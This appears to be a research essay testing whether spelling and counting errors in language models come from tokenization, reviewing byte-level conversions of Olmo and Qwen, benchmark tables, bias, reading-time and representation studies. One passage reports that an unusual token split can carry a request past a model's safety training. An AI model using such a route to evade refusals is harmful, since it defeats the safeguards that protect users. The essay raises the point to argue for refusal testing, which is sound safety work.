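The arithmetic's success suggests that after 173 billion bytes of training, Bolmo's middle still represents instructions, and whatever else the weight change acts on, in much the way it did when it processed tokens. The effect of a weight change depends on the surrounding weights, so adding it to an unrelated network would most likely produce nonsense. The arithmetic would also have failed if training had reorganised Bolmo's middle around letters. Equal exam scores can't show that the representations stayed similar, because two models may get the same answers by different means.

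This is the best evidence so far that tokenization quirks are peripheral. Letter scores rose, general scores barely moved compared with the control, and one trained behaviour carried over intact. That last result is more relevant to the dispute about values than anything in the earlier comparisons, because developers use post-training to teach a model what to refuse as well as how to follow instructions. But nobody has tested refusals, honesty or any other value in Bolmo, and keeping to a word limit is weak evidence about them.

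A sceptic can also object that the researchers designed the converted model to resemble the original. They copied the middle layers from Olmo 3, trained the new parts to give those layers the kind of input they already handled, kept the tokenizer's boundaries and reused its embeddings. If a model keeps its concepts through this conversion, that shows developers can change the input format without disturbing the concepts, but not that the concepts never depended on tokens, since they had already formed in layers trained on tokens.

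The objection is valid, but it concerns how the concepts arose rather than where the letter errors start. Those errors could still be peripheral in a finished model even if tokens influenced its early training. The imitation also could have failed. The Llama conversion kept the original model's middle layers too, yet it lost 17 points on easy science questions.

A more demanding conversion would remove both the token table and the units that the inherited layers were trained on. In the 27-billion-parameter model of Zhang and colleagues, the inherited layers process single bytes.

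## A 27-billion-parameter model converted to single bytes

In Zhang and colleagues' conversion of Qwen3.8-27B, all 64 inherited layers run once per byte, so layers trained on tokens have to process single letters and thirds of Chinese characters. Unlike Bolmo, the converted model keeps no embeddings for longer strings. Qwen3.8-27B is also a finished assistant with a thinking mode, so this comparison is closer than the earlier ones to the chatbots in which people notice spelling errors.

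### The bytes already in the vocabulary

Qwen's vocabulary includes the 256 single bytes to encode characters that have no token of their own, so the researchers needed no new embeddings. They deleted every merged token and kept 384 entries: the 256 bytes, 35 special symbols (such as the markers that open and close a turn) and 93 placeholders. The model's 64 layers started from their existing weights.

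Before further training, the cut-down model predicted text very badly, at 4.43 bits per byte in English and 3.02 in Chinese. After 100 training steps, the English figure had fallen to 0.58, about the same as the original model's. The Chinese figure was still 2.02 and caught up only towards the end of training.

The same team investigated the reason in a later paper, *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026). It estimates that the bytes for English letters, digits and punctuation were among the best-trained entries in the old vocabulary. The bytes that make up Chinese characters had also occurred often, probably hundreds of millions of times each, but nearly always as parts of rare characters, because common characters had reached the model as whole tokens.

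English may have had a second advantage. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that token-based models handle text split into characters by rebuilding the words internally rather than reasoning about the characters. If Qwen could already do this in English, the conversion could build on that ability.

### Training on the original model's answers

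The first stage took 47.5 hours on eight GPUs and taught the model how bytes make up characters. The training data combined equal amounts of a dictionary of 12,126 Chinese characters, a dictionary of 141,361 words, and general dialogue. The dictionary entries were conversations in which the assistant gave an entry, translated it between Chinese and English, and answered a follow-up question. The facts came from published dictionaries, and the original Qwen model wrote the replies.

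The second stage took 131 hours and used mostly Wikipedia articles, along with more of the word dictionary and more dialogue. Over both stages, the model trained on 4.77 billion bytes of target text, 54% of it from Wikipedia and 40% from the dictionaries.

The researchers had the original model write all the replies because of earlier trials on other models. Training a model on its own current answers had left its accuracy unchanged at 49%, while four recipes that used answers from elsewhere had lowered accuracy by 5 to 14 points, however good those answers were. Using the original model's replies is a sensible way to preserve its abilities, but it complicates the test of invariance, because a byte-level model that answers like the original may have kept the original's habits or may have been trained to imitate them.

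### Letter tasks without thinking

With thinking off, the conversion raised the average score on CUTE from 75.2% to 84.0%. On EXECUTE, the score rose from 76.0% to 83.2% in English and from 81.6% to 93.9% in Chinese. The table shows percentage scores on CUTE's letter tasks and on four tasks from the researchers' own set on Chinese characters. The scores with thinking on come from only 100 questions per task.

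| Task | Thinking off: tokens | Thinking off: bytes | Thinking on: tokens | Thinking on: bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a letter | 83.8 | 94.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Inserting letters | 21.2 | 44.2 | 85 | 95 |
| Deleting letters | 67.5 | 82.8 | 94 | 98 |
| Substituting letters | 37.2 | 71.2 | 88 | 97 |
| Swapping letters | 11.0 | 22.5 | 94 | 100 |
| Closer in spelling | 68.0 | 84.5 | 67 | 48 |
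| Chinese: counting | 12.0 | 36.5 | 93 | 100 |
| Chinese: character at a given position | 23.0 | 24.5 | 96 | 100 |
| Chinese: position of a given character | 22.0 | 35.0 | 95 | 100 |
| Chinese: reversing | 6.0 | 25.5 | 59 | 93 |

Most of Bolmo's improvement on CUTE came from exercises modelled on the test, and these helped its token-based control almost as much. Zhang and colleagues list no such exercises in their training materials, so practice is unlikely to explain their model's 34-point rise in substitution. That rise is better evidence than Bolmo's improvement that a model can use letters once it receives them. But even at this size, access to the letters doesn't replace practice. The converted model swaps letters correctly in fewer than a quarter of words, while the much smaller flat models of Wang and colleagues did so almost every time after fine-tuning.

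The conversion did not hurt the model's performance on CUTE's word tasks. Its score for swapping words rose from 76.8% to 92.8%, and its other word-task scores changed by 1.5 points or less. This supports Edman and Fraser's suspicion that patches, which this model lacks, interfere with editing words.

In Chinese, the largest gain on EXECUTE was in swapping characters, from 48.5% to 91.5%. Part of this gain may have little to do with the input format, because the token-based Llama 3.3 did just as well on this task when Edman and colleagues tested it.

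For counting and position, the removal prediction fails when the model has to answer immediately. The four Chinese scores rise from between 6% and 23% to between 25% and 37%, and naming the character at a given position hardly improves. The tokenizer was not the main obstacle on these tasks, since 64% of Qwen's tokens in Chinese text are single characters. Bytes also add a difficulty, because a Chinese character usually takes three of them. The fifth character of a sentence then starts at the thirteenth byte, so the model has to count in threes.

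### Thinking as a substitute for access to letters

With thinking enabled, a token-based model can spell a word out before it answers. The original Qwen then swaps letters correctly 94% of the time instead of 11%. Its CUTE average rises to 89.4%, and the byte-level model's lead shrinks from 8.8 points to 1.9.

That average understates the byte-level model's lead. The byte-level model did worse than the original at deleting words (56% against 64%) and at choosing the word closer in spelling (48% against 67%), because many of its answers were cut off at the length limit. For both models, correct and cut-off answers add up to almost exactly 100% on these two tasks, so nearly every finished answer was right. On the four letter-editing tasks, where few answers were cut off, the byte-level model averaged 97.5% and the original 90.3%. Without thinking, they averaged 55.2% and 34.2% on the same tasks.

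Thinking improves counting far more than changing the input format does. Bytes alone raise the Chinese counting score by 24.5 points, and thinking alone raises it by 81. This fits the earlier finding that counting needs both access to the items being counted and a place to keep a tally.

Other recent tests show less consistent benefits. *SyntaxBench* (2026) compares models on character-level tasks with thinking on and off. Thinking lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on a palindrome test by 6.6 points and made no difference for Gemma 4 31B on four tasks it could already do. With or without thinking, none of the models could reliably extract the part of a string between given positions. According to *SubTokenTest* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model did worse than its non-reasoning base on most tasks because longer reasoning added noise without correcting the misread letters. The much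 larger DeepSeek-R1 sometimes kept repeating its reasoning about a single row of a game board. Writing letters out seems to help only models that spell reliably and don't reason for too long.

The two remedies also differ in how much they slow the model down. Thinking takes the original Qwen hundreds or thousands of tokens per question, but only on questions that need it. Converting the model to bytes slows down everything it writes. On the same GPU, the converted model writes 7.7 Chinese characters per second, compared with 33.1 for the original.

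Comparing the original model with thinking on and off also supports the view that these errors start at the input, without any change to the tokenizer. The weights are the same in both modes, so a model that swaps letters correctly 94% of the time with thinking on has both the spelling and the concept of swapping. It lacks a form of the word in which it can swap letters immediately.

### General ability

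The next table compares general abilities. GSM8K and MATH-500 contain math problems, MMLU-Pro contains exam questions in English, and C-Eval contains exam questions in Chinese. HumanEval+ tests programming, and IFEval tests instruction following. The intervals are 95% paired-bootstrap intervals for the change after conversion, in percentage points. The researchers give none for IFEval.

| Test | Thinking off: tokens | Thinking off: bytes | Interval | Thinking on: tokens | Thinking on: bytes | Interval |
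|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.4 | 96.0 | −1.2 to +0.5 | 97.0 | 93.0 | −5.3 to −2.9 |
| MATH-500 | 92.8 | 93.6 | −1.6 to +3.2 | 94.0 | 95.4 | −0.8 to +3.6 |
| HumanEval+ | 92.7 | 90.2 | −6.7 to +1.8 | 90.2 | 88.4 | −7.3 to +3.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 79.4 | 78.1 | −3.3 to +0.7 | 80.1 | 78.8 | −3.3 to +0.6 |
| C-Eval | 88.1 | 83.4 | −6.5 to −3.0 | 89.9 | 85.4 | −6.3 to −2.8 |
| IFEval | 81.9 | 76.2 | | 87.8 | 88.2 | |

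MATH-500, HumanEval+ and MMLU-Pro scores show no detectable change in either mode. But if a difference of up to two points counts as negligible, only one of the ten intervals shows equivalence: GSM8K with thinking off. Programming ability could have fallen by as much as seven points.

Even so, the scores address one objection to the Bolmo experiment, which is that its middle layers still received text in nearly the same pieces as before. Here the model solves more than 93% of the MATH-500 problems one byte at a time, using layers that learned mathematics from tokens. Tokens may have helped the model acquire these abilities during its original training, but the converted model can use them without tokens.

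The losses are harder to explain. C-Eval fell by about 4.5 points in both modes. GSM8K fell by 4 points with thinking on, and only four answers reached the length limit, so unfinished reasoning is not the cause. Instruction following fell by 5.7 points with thinking off and not at all with thinking on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the converted model lacked further post-training in following instructions. The training data may also have contributed to the drop with thinking off, because the original model wrote all the training replies with thinking on.

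### Lost sounds and strokes

The largest single loss was in knowledge about Chinese characters. With thinking off, the original model identified which of four characters sounds the same as a given one 96.5% of the time, and the converted model did so 57.5% of the time. Accuracy fell from 63.0% to 47.0% at counting a character's strokes, and from 98.0% to 91.5% at giving its pronunciation.

The homophone score overstates how much the model forgot. The model could pronounce 91.5% of characters, so it had most of the knowledge the task requires. Of its 85 wrong homophone answers, 71 were the first option, which looks more like a default choice than a mistake about sound. With thinking on, it scored 88% on both homophones and pronunciation, so it could compare pronunciations once it could write them down. The original scored 99% on both. Stroke counting did not recover, scoring 34% compared with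 the original's 69%.

These losses occurred even though the character dictionary included pronunciations and the test drew its characters from the same list. One plausible reason is that the original model had tied such facts to the embeddings of whole characters, which the researchers deleted. The result is roughly the reverse of the strawberry error, in which a token-based model handles a word's meaning but is unreliable about its letters. The converted model can rearrange characters but is less reliable about how they sound.

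The invariance prediction fails here, but the failure is close to the input. The lost facts are about the written symbols, and nothing in these results suggests that the model's understanding of what the characters stand for had changed. Between the two training stages, the researchers came closer to testing whether it had.

### The terminology probe

At the end of the first stage, Zhang and colleagues asked the model in five ways about 12 technical terms, such as "gradient descent" and "hash table", and judged the answers by hand.

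| Form of the question | Correct after the first stage |
|---|---|
| English term given, Chinese term wanted | 0 of 12 |
| Chinese term given, English term wanted | 6 of 12 |
| Question and answer in Chinese | 6 of 12 |
| Question in English, answer in Chinese | 11 of 12 |
| Question in Chinese with the English term added | 12 of 12 |

They conclude that the knowledge was intact and that only the link between Chinese word forms and concepts had broken. The best evidence is the comparison between the third and last rows. Both questions were in Chinese, and adding the English term corrected the model's answers for all six terms it had got wrong. If the English term made no difference, six changes in the same direction would occur only about 3% of the time. The fourth row shows that the model could also write sensible Chinese about nearly all the terms, even when it could not produce their Chinese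 names on request.

This is like knowing what a thing is but being unable to think of the word. It is the most direct evidence in these comparisons that a model's concepts can survive damage to the symbols that normally lead to them.

Twelve terms are enough to show that the forms of the question differed, but too few to measure by how much. A score of 0 out of 12 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%. The terms named in the paper all come from computing, where English dominates the literature, so the model may have relied on English for these concepts from the start. Terms such as "filial piety", which Chinese texts discuss far more than English ones, would be a harder test. Correct answers about a hash table also show only that the model can still define it, and a concept includes more than its definition.

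By step 3,000 of the second stage, the model gave the Chinese term for all 12 English ones, and the English term for 10 of the 12 Chinese ones. We would expect a quick recovery if training only had to reconnect words to existing concepts. But the second stage also included the Chinese-English word dictionary, so the model could have learned the pairs directly from it. Leaving these 12 terms out of the dictionary, as the Bolmo team did with its test words, would have ruled this out.

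### Faults specific to byte models

Switching to bytes replaces each token choice with about four byte choices, which introduces new errors. Zhang and colleagues describe several, some from pilot models.

- **Endless answers.** When a pilot model always chose the most probable byte, 34 of its 198 answers to a science test reached the limit of 16,384 bytes without giving a result. The token-based original had no such failures. About half of these answers repeated a short string forever, and the others kept reconsidering.
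- **Repetition.** In 46% of the converted model's answers, a sequence of eight units recurred, compared with 6% and 13% for two unrelated models. Counting only loops and repeated sentences, the rate was 4% to 6%. There is no figure for the original Qwen on the same prompts, so it is unclear how much of the repetition is due to bytes.
- **Wrong or invalid characters.** A Chinese character takes three choices, and one unlucky choice spoils it. In one sample, a superscript turned into a currency sign that starts with the same byte. Other combinations form no character at all.

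A common remedy for repetition lowers the probability of every symbol the model has already used. This fails with bytes because a model uses nearly all the common ones within a few words.

Models that use tokenizers can also produce invalid characters. In *UTF-8 Plumbing*, Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025) prove that any tokenizer with incomplete characters in its vocabulary allows invalid output, and Qwen's original vocabulary has such entries. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) hypothesizes that invalid bytes can also make a model repeat itself.

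No human writer confuses a superscript with a currency sign because they share a first byte. Such errors are at least as alien as miscounting the r's in "strawberry", and they obviously come from the encoding. Changing the input format has replaced some quirks with others. The peripheral-quirk hypothesis would lead us to expect this, although its removal prediction covers only the old quirks.

The attempt to reduce repetition gives the hypothesis less support. In an additional experiment, the researchers trained the converted model to prefer its clean answers to its repetitive ones. The share of bad answers fell from 11.9% to 7.7%, but accuracy on 300 school mathematics problems fell from 97.7% to 80.7%. Fine-tuning on short, correct answers first brought accuracy back to 92.7%. Further rounds reduced bad answers to 0.2%, largely because the model had almost stopped reasoning, with 211 of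 252 reasoning passages shorter than 60 characters. A fault that starts in the encoding can therefore be hard to train away without affecting reasoning, though the same training might also have harmed a token-based model.

### Dictionaries, a single run and no control

The main weakness of the comparison is that only the converted model received further training. In the Bolmo study, a control showed that further training without the switch to bytes accounted for most of the change in mathematics and on CUTE, and such training might also explain some of Qwen's gains and losses. The training text may have contributed to the losses, because in the researchers' own trials, text the model had not written itself tended to lower accuracy, and more than half of the conversion text was Wikipedia. The 4.5-point drop on C-Eval could come from that text, from the switch to bytes, or from both.

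The dictionaries complicate the Chinese results in the other direction, because they gave the model extensive practice with single characters, which may have helped it rearrange them. The dictionaries are a less likely cause of the gains in English letter editing.

Results in other languages show how hard it is to tell the causes apart. Zhang and colleagues ran three short tasks in each of 22 languages, although the further training had covered only Chinese and English. With thinking off, the converted model copied a sentence perfectly in every language, but it wrote acceptable translations and answers in only 11, compared with 21 for the original. When asked in Hindi for the capital of India, it answered "Hindi". The researchers attribute the failures to the missing training text, but that can't fully explain them. The converted model could still handle Russian but not Korean, and the further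 training included neither. Earlier practice with bytes doesn't explain the difference either, since the old tokenizer had split Korean into bytes far more often than Russian, according to estimates in the researchers' follow-up. Perhaps the converted model kept its Russian because the original was better at Russian than Korean.

The researchers also carried out the conversion only once, so another run might have lost different abilities. They ran the byte-level model, but not the original, with a program that blocks invalid characters, breaks loops and cuts off overlong reasoning. With thinking on, an early and stricter version of this program raised a pilot model's score on a science test from 48.0% to 60.6%, so the program may also have raised the byte-level model's scores in that mode.

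None of the tests covers refusals, honesty or other values. Such a test would be easy to add, but a match between the two models would be hard to interpret because the byte-level model learned to write dialogue from the original's replies.

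## Failures that tokenization does not explain

The invariance prediction is that if the input format is peripheral, a byte-level model and its token-based twin should get equal exam scores, miss the same questions, show the same biases and make the same judgements. They should even share odd failures that have nothing to do with tokens.

### Equal scores and different answers

Maliyawala and Lisal report that their byte-level and token-based models each answered 28.46% of 10,042 HellaSwag questions correctly, but the two models agreed on only 8,700 questions. If "agreed" means that both were right or both were wrong, each model got 671 questions right that the other got wrong, nearly a quarter of its correct answers.

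Two unrelated models with this accuracy would agree on about 59% of the questions, so 86.6% agreement still suggests that these two have a lot in common. But part of this agreement may come from the scoring. Each model chose the ending with the highest total probability, which favours short endings regardless of the model's ability, and the scores are only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. The study also has no second token-based model as a baseline.

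### Errors that favour probable answers

*Embers of Autoregression* traces some errors to the training objective instead of the tokenizer. Language models learn to predict text, so they should do better when the right answer is probable text, even in tasks where probability is irrelevant.

"Embers of Autoregression" (2023) tested whether GPT-4 could decode sentences written in rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The first set contained 100 sentences from a news site. For the second, a program replaced some words with improbable ones that had the same number of letters and tokens, so "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" The third set contained the sentences from the second with their words shuffled. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the news sentences correctly and 13% of the shuffled ones.

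GPT-4's mistakes also tended toward more probable words, as expected. When the correct answer ended "a bridge of their owl", it wrote "own" instead of "owl". In a set of sentences that each had one word altered this way, it gave the original, more probable word more often than the correct one.

The tokenizer may have made the cipher task harder, because the cipher operates on letters. Tokenization is a less likely explanation for a second result, because that task was to reverse the order of the words in a list. GPT-4 succeeded 97% of the time when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 53% of the time when it was a jumble of words.

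McCoy, Yao and colleagues (*When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, 2024) repeated some of these tests with an early version of OpenAI's o1, which reasons in writing before it answers. On the cipher, o1 scored 92% for the most probable answers and 47% for the least probable. It was far more accurate than GPT-4 on both, but its gap was wider, at 45 points compared with 38. o1 also wrote more reasoning when the answer was improbable.

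Written reasoning removed most of Qwen's errors in swapping letters but did not remove this effect in o1. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ. No one seems to have published a repeat with models from 2025 or 2026, so the size of the effect in current systems is unknown.

### Why a byte-level model should share the effect

*Embers of Autoregression* explains the effect with Bayes' rule:

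P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) · P(answer)

Here the question is the sentence in cipher. For a perfect decoder, the first factor on the right is zero for every answer but one, so the second makes no difference. But a model that is uncertain whether some letters stand for "owl" or "own" assigns both some probability, and the second factor then favours "own". The researchers argue that any system trained to predict text should behave roughly as if it calculated these two factors when it is uncertain about the task, but they don't claim that the network actually calculates them.

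This argument applies to bytes as well as tokens. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, whichever kind they are, and a byte-level model trained on the same text also has to learn that "own" is more probable than "owl" at the end of that sentence. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) proves that every token-based model has a statistically equivalent process that produces text byte by byte, and gives a method for calculating the next-byte probabilities without further training.

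That result concerns one model described in two ways, so it can't show what a separately trained byte-level model would learn. The training objective also changes slightly when the symbols change, though Gigant and colleagues found that this hardly affects how well a byte-level model predicts text.

A byte-level model should therefore show the effect, but perhaps not equally on every task. Better access to letters would make it less unsure about the cipher, so its preference for probable text would matter less. The gap might shrink on rot-13 even if that preference had not changed. Reversing word order would be a better test, since knowing the letters helps little there. None of the comparisons from ByT5 to the Qwen conversion includes either task. If a byte-level model made plenty of errors when reversing word order but still showed no effect, that would be evidence against the explanation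 from the training objective.

### Biases and treatment of people

Researchers have also tested token-based models for biases known from human psychology. Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024) survey this work in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* and report their own tests of six biases in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One of the simplest to measure is order bias, in which a model's choice depends on the order of the options. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of multilingual models, reports that every version tested favoured the first option, though versions tuned to follow instructions did so less strongly.

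No such set of tests seems to exist for a byte-level model. Zhang and colleagues converted Qwen into a byte-level model, and most of its wrong answers about Chinese homophones were the first option, which hints at a bias toward that option. But the original Qwen made only seven errors on that test, too few to show whether it had the same bias.

*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) provides the most suitable models for a wider comparison. Its 14 models share a design and training recipe but use different tokenizers, and one of them reads bytes. Each has about a billion parameters, not counting those for the vocabulary. The paper tests them on easy questions altered with misspellings, unusual characters and other changes that people might make. The table shows the percentage of its original accuracy that the byte-level model lost on the altered questions, and the range for the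 13 token-based models.

| Change to the question | Byte-level model | Token-based models |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar errors, English | 4 | 5 to 18 |
| Changed word forms, English | 27 | 18 to 31 |
| Typos and other noise, English | 14 | 10 to 19 |
| Typos and other noise, other languages | 18 | 18 to 25 |
| Scientific notation and diagrams | 29 | 10 to 43 |
| Decorative characters | 53 | 11 to 61 |
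| Average over all categories | 22 | 17 to 27 |

The byte-level model falls slightly outside the range of the token-based models only on English spelling and grammar errors. In these tests, switching from tokens to bytes mattered no more than switching from one tokenizer to another, which mildly supports invariance. However, the comparison is confounded because the models trained on different amounts of text. Each saw about 100 billion symbols, which came to 100 gigabytes for the byte-level model and 471 gigabytes for the model using the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 2. The benchmark also measures robustness rather than bias.

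Other research suggests that tokenizers can affect how models treat people. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) compared matching sentences in standard American English and African American Vernacular English and found that all three common types of tokenizer split the dialect into more pieces. *Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, cites evidence that byte-pair encoding significantly influences how models misgender people. Testing a byte-level model would show how much of this is due to the tokenizer. Using bytes would remove the extra splits, but rare dialects and pronouns would still be rare in the training text.

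Whether a model refuses a request may also depend on how the request is split into tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues cite Geh and others, who found that an unusual split can get a request past a model's safety training while preserving its meaning. *StochasTok* (2025) reports a more general failure, in which an ordinarily trained model's output quickly stopped making sense when the same prompt was split differently. Training on randomly varied splits made the model much more consistent.

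These results don't show that a byte-level model would have different values. A model that learns to refuse requests in bytes from the start has no unusual splits to be confused by. Converting a token-based model to bytes is riskier because it changes the encoding after safety training. The evidence from unusual splits is a good reason to repeat the refusal tests on any converted assistant.

### Human reading times

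People tend to slow down at words they don't expect, so researchers can use reading times to compare language models with people directly. A word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives it based on the words before it, estimates how unexpected the word is. Researchers check how well surprisal predicts the time people spend on each word.

Oh and Schuler (2024), in *The Impact of Token Granularity*, trained small models with 11 vocabulary sizes, from 256 to 128,000 entries, on the same Wikipedia text. The smallest vocabulary consists of 158 single characters and some short strings, so the model that uses it is close to character-level but is not byte-level. They measured how much each model's surprisal improved predictions of reading times in five English datasets, using a statistical model that already included the length and frequency of each word.

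Averaged over three model sizes, a vocabulary of about 8,000 entries gave the best predictions. The smallest models, with 2.6 million parameters, improved log likelihood by 3,977 with that vocabulary and by 3,675 with the near-character one. The differences were much smaller for the largest models, with 88 million parameters. Oh and Schuler suggest that larger models learn similar predictions whatever units they start from, as the invariance prediction implies.

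The advantage of medium-sized vocabularies existed before training. An untrained model gives every token about the same probability, so a word's surprisal depends only on how many tokens it has. With a near-character vocabulary, this count mostly tracks word length, which the statistical model already includes. With a very large vocabulary, most words are single tokens and get the same surprisal. With a medium-sized vocabulary, the count reflects both length and frequency, and people read short, common words faster. Part of the match with human readers therefore came from the tokenizer rather than from what the model had learned.

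*Words, Subwords, and Morphemes* (2023) found no significant difference in how well models using BPE tokens, meaningful word parts or whole words fit human reading times. But with BPE, surprisal rose sharply from unsplit words to words split in two, then stayed about level for words split into three or four pieces, which makes BPE less realistic as a model of human reading.

Oh and Schuler also tested sentences that mislead the reader, such as "The suspect sent the file deserved further investigation". Most people first take "sent" as the main verb and slow down when "deserved" shows they were wrong. Earlier studies found that this slowdown is ten to a hundred times as large as language models predict. Models with larger vocabularies generally gave the critical word a lower probability, but the slowdown they predicted was far smaller than the human one at every vocabulary size. The choice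 of tokens therefore doesn't explain this difference from people either, at least in models this small.

### Internal representations

Researchers can also compare what happens inside two models. A common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Both models process the same n questions, and for each model the researchers record one internal vector per question, usually at the last position of the input. This gives two tables, X and Y, with one row per question. After centring the columns on zero, they calculate

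CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if both models arrange the questions in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if the two arrangements have no linear relation. The vectors may differ in length, and the models may split the text differently, so the method would work for a byte-level and a token-based model.

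None of the byte-level studies described so far reports this comparison. A result would need a baseline, such as the CKA values of 0.595 to 0.881 that *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reports for independently trained language models. A score of 0.7 between a byte-level model and its token-based twin would fall within that range.

Even a high score would not settle the question of judgement. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares 14 models on 800 problems, and its subtitle describes models that "agree on representations but disagree on reasoning".

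The available tests of word meaning are old and indirect. *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019) used a model that predicts one character at a time. The researchers gave it single words, each followed by a space, and took its internal vector at the space. They checked whether words that people rate as similar had similar vectors. The match was weaker than for the best methods of the time, and the researchers blamed this partly on how they extracted the vectors. *Word-Level Representation From Bytes For Language Modeling* (2022) examined word vectors that a single layer had built from bytes. These vectors reflected spelling more than meaning, so "live" was very close to "liver". The researchers believe later layers add the meaning, but they tested only the vectors that enter those layers.

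### The missing experiment

No existing pair of models is quite right for testing biases and judgements. Maliyawala and Lisal's paired models were trained on the same text, but they are too weak for their answers to questions about honesty or fairness to mean much. The models from *TokSuite* are larger but were not trained as assistants. Zhang and colleagues' model is a capable assistant, but it was trained on the original model's replies.

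A better experiment would train a byte-level model and a token-based model from scratch on the same text until both could follow instructions, then give them the same post-training. The post-training examples would have to come from people or a third model. A second token-based model with a different random initialization would provide the baseline.

The researchers would then run the same tests on all three models. The tests could cover order bias, word reversal, choices between honesty and tact, and requests that an assistant should refuse. Beforehand, the researchers would decide what counts as a biased answer and set the margin for an equivalence test.

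Such a test needs many questions. Suppose that each model gives the biased answer half the time, which is where the uncertainty is greatest. With n independent questions per model, the 95% interval for the difference between them reaches

1.96 · √(0.25/n + 0.25/n)

to either side. For this to equal 0.03, or three percentage points, n must be 0.5 · (1.96/0.03)², which is about 2,100.

An interval of plus or minus three points can establish equivalence within three points only if the observed difference is exactly zero. With a margin of five points, the observed difference could be as large as two, and models with identical rates of bias would pass the equivalence test about 81% of the time. Each bias needs its own set of questions, because an average across biases could hide differences in opposite directions.

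Comparing two models takes fewer questions if both are given the same ones and usually answer alike. If they differ on one question in five, about 850 questions are enough. But rewordings of the same question don't count as independent questions. The *TokSuite* benchmark has about 5,000 items, but they are variants of only 40 general questions in five languages and 64 questions on mathematics and science.

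### From peripheral quirks to shared concepts

If this experiment found no differences beyond the margin, and the byte-level model no longer made spelling errors, the peripheral-quirk hypothesis would have passed its hardest test. Whether this result would also support the view that models share human concepts and values depends on what the spelling errors were evidence for.

Someone might start with even odds that a model's concepts are humanlike, and believe that letter errors are three times as likely if the concepts are alien. Seeing such errors would lower their estimate from 50% to 25%. If they then learned that the tokenizer produces the errors whatever the model's concepts are like, the errors would be equally likely in both cases, and the estimate would return to 50%. It wouldn't rise further, because removing an objection only restores the earlier estimate.

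If two models reach the same judgements from different symbols, those judgements probably come from something the models share, such as the training text. People wrote most of that text, so this fits the humanlike view. But the models also share a training objective, which could give both of them the same non-human habits.

The preference for probable answers may be one of these habits. People share it to some degree, since they overlook misprints by reading the word they expect, but its extent in language models is harder to recognise as human. In 2023, GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences when the cipher moved each letter by one place and 76% when it moved them by three, but only 2% when it moved them by two. A person who can decode the first and third ciphers can also decode the second. *Embers of Autoregression* attributes the difference to how often each cipher appears online. If this is correct,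 a byte-level model trained on the same text would have the same gap. The invariance prediction would then be right, but the behaviour the two models shared would be unlike human behaviour.

Comparing one model with another therefore can't show whether either has human concepts. Researchers would have to compare both with people, as the reading-time studies do, for example by testing whether the models group words or judge cases of dishonesty as people do. Even close agreement would not show that a model shares human values, because a model can predict what an honest person would say without being honest.
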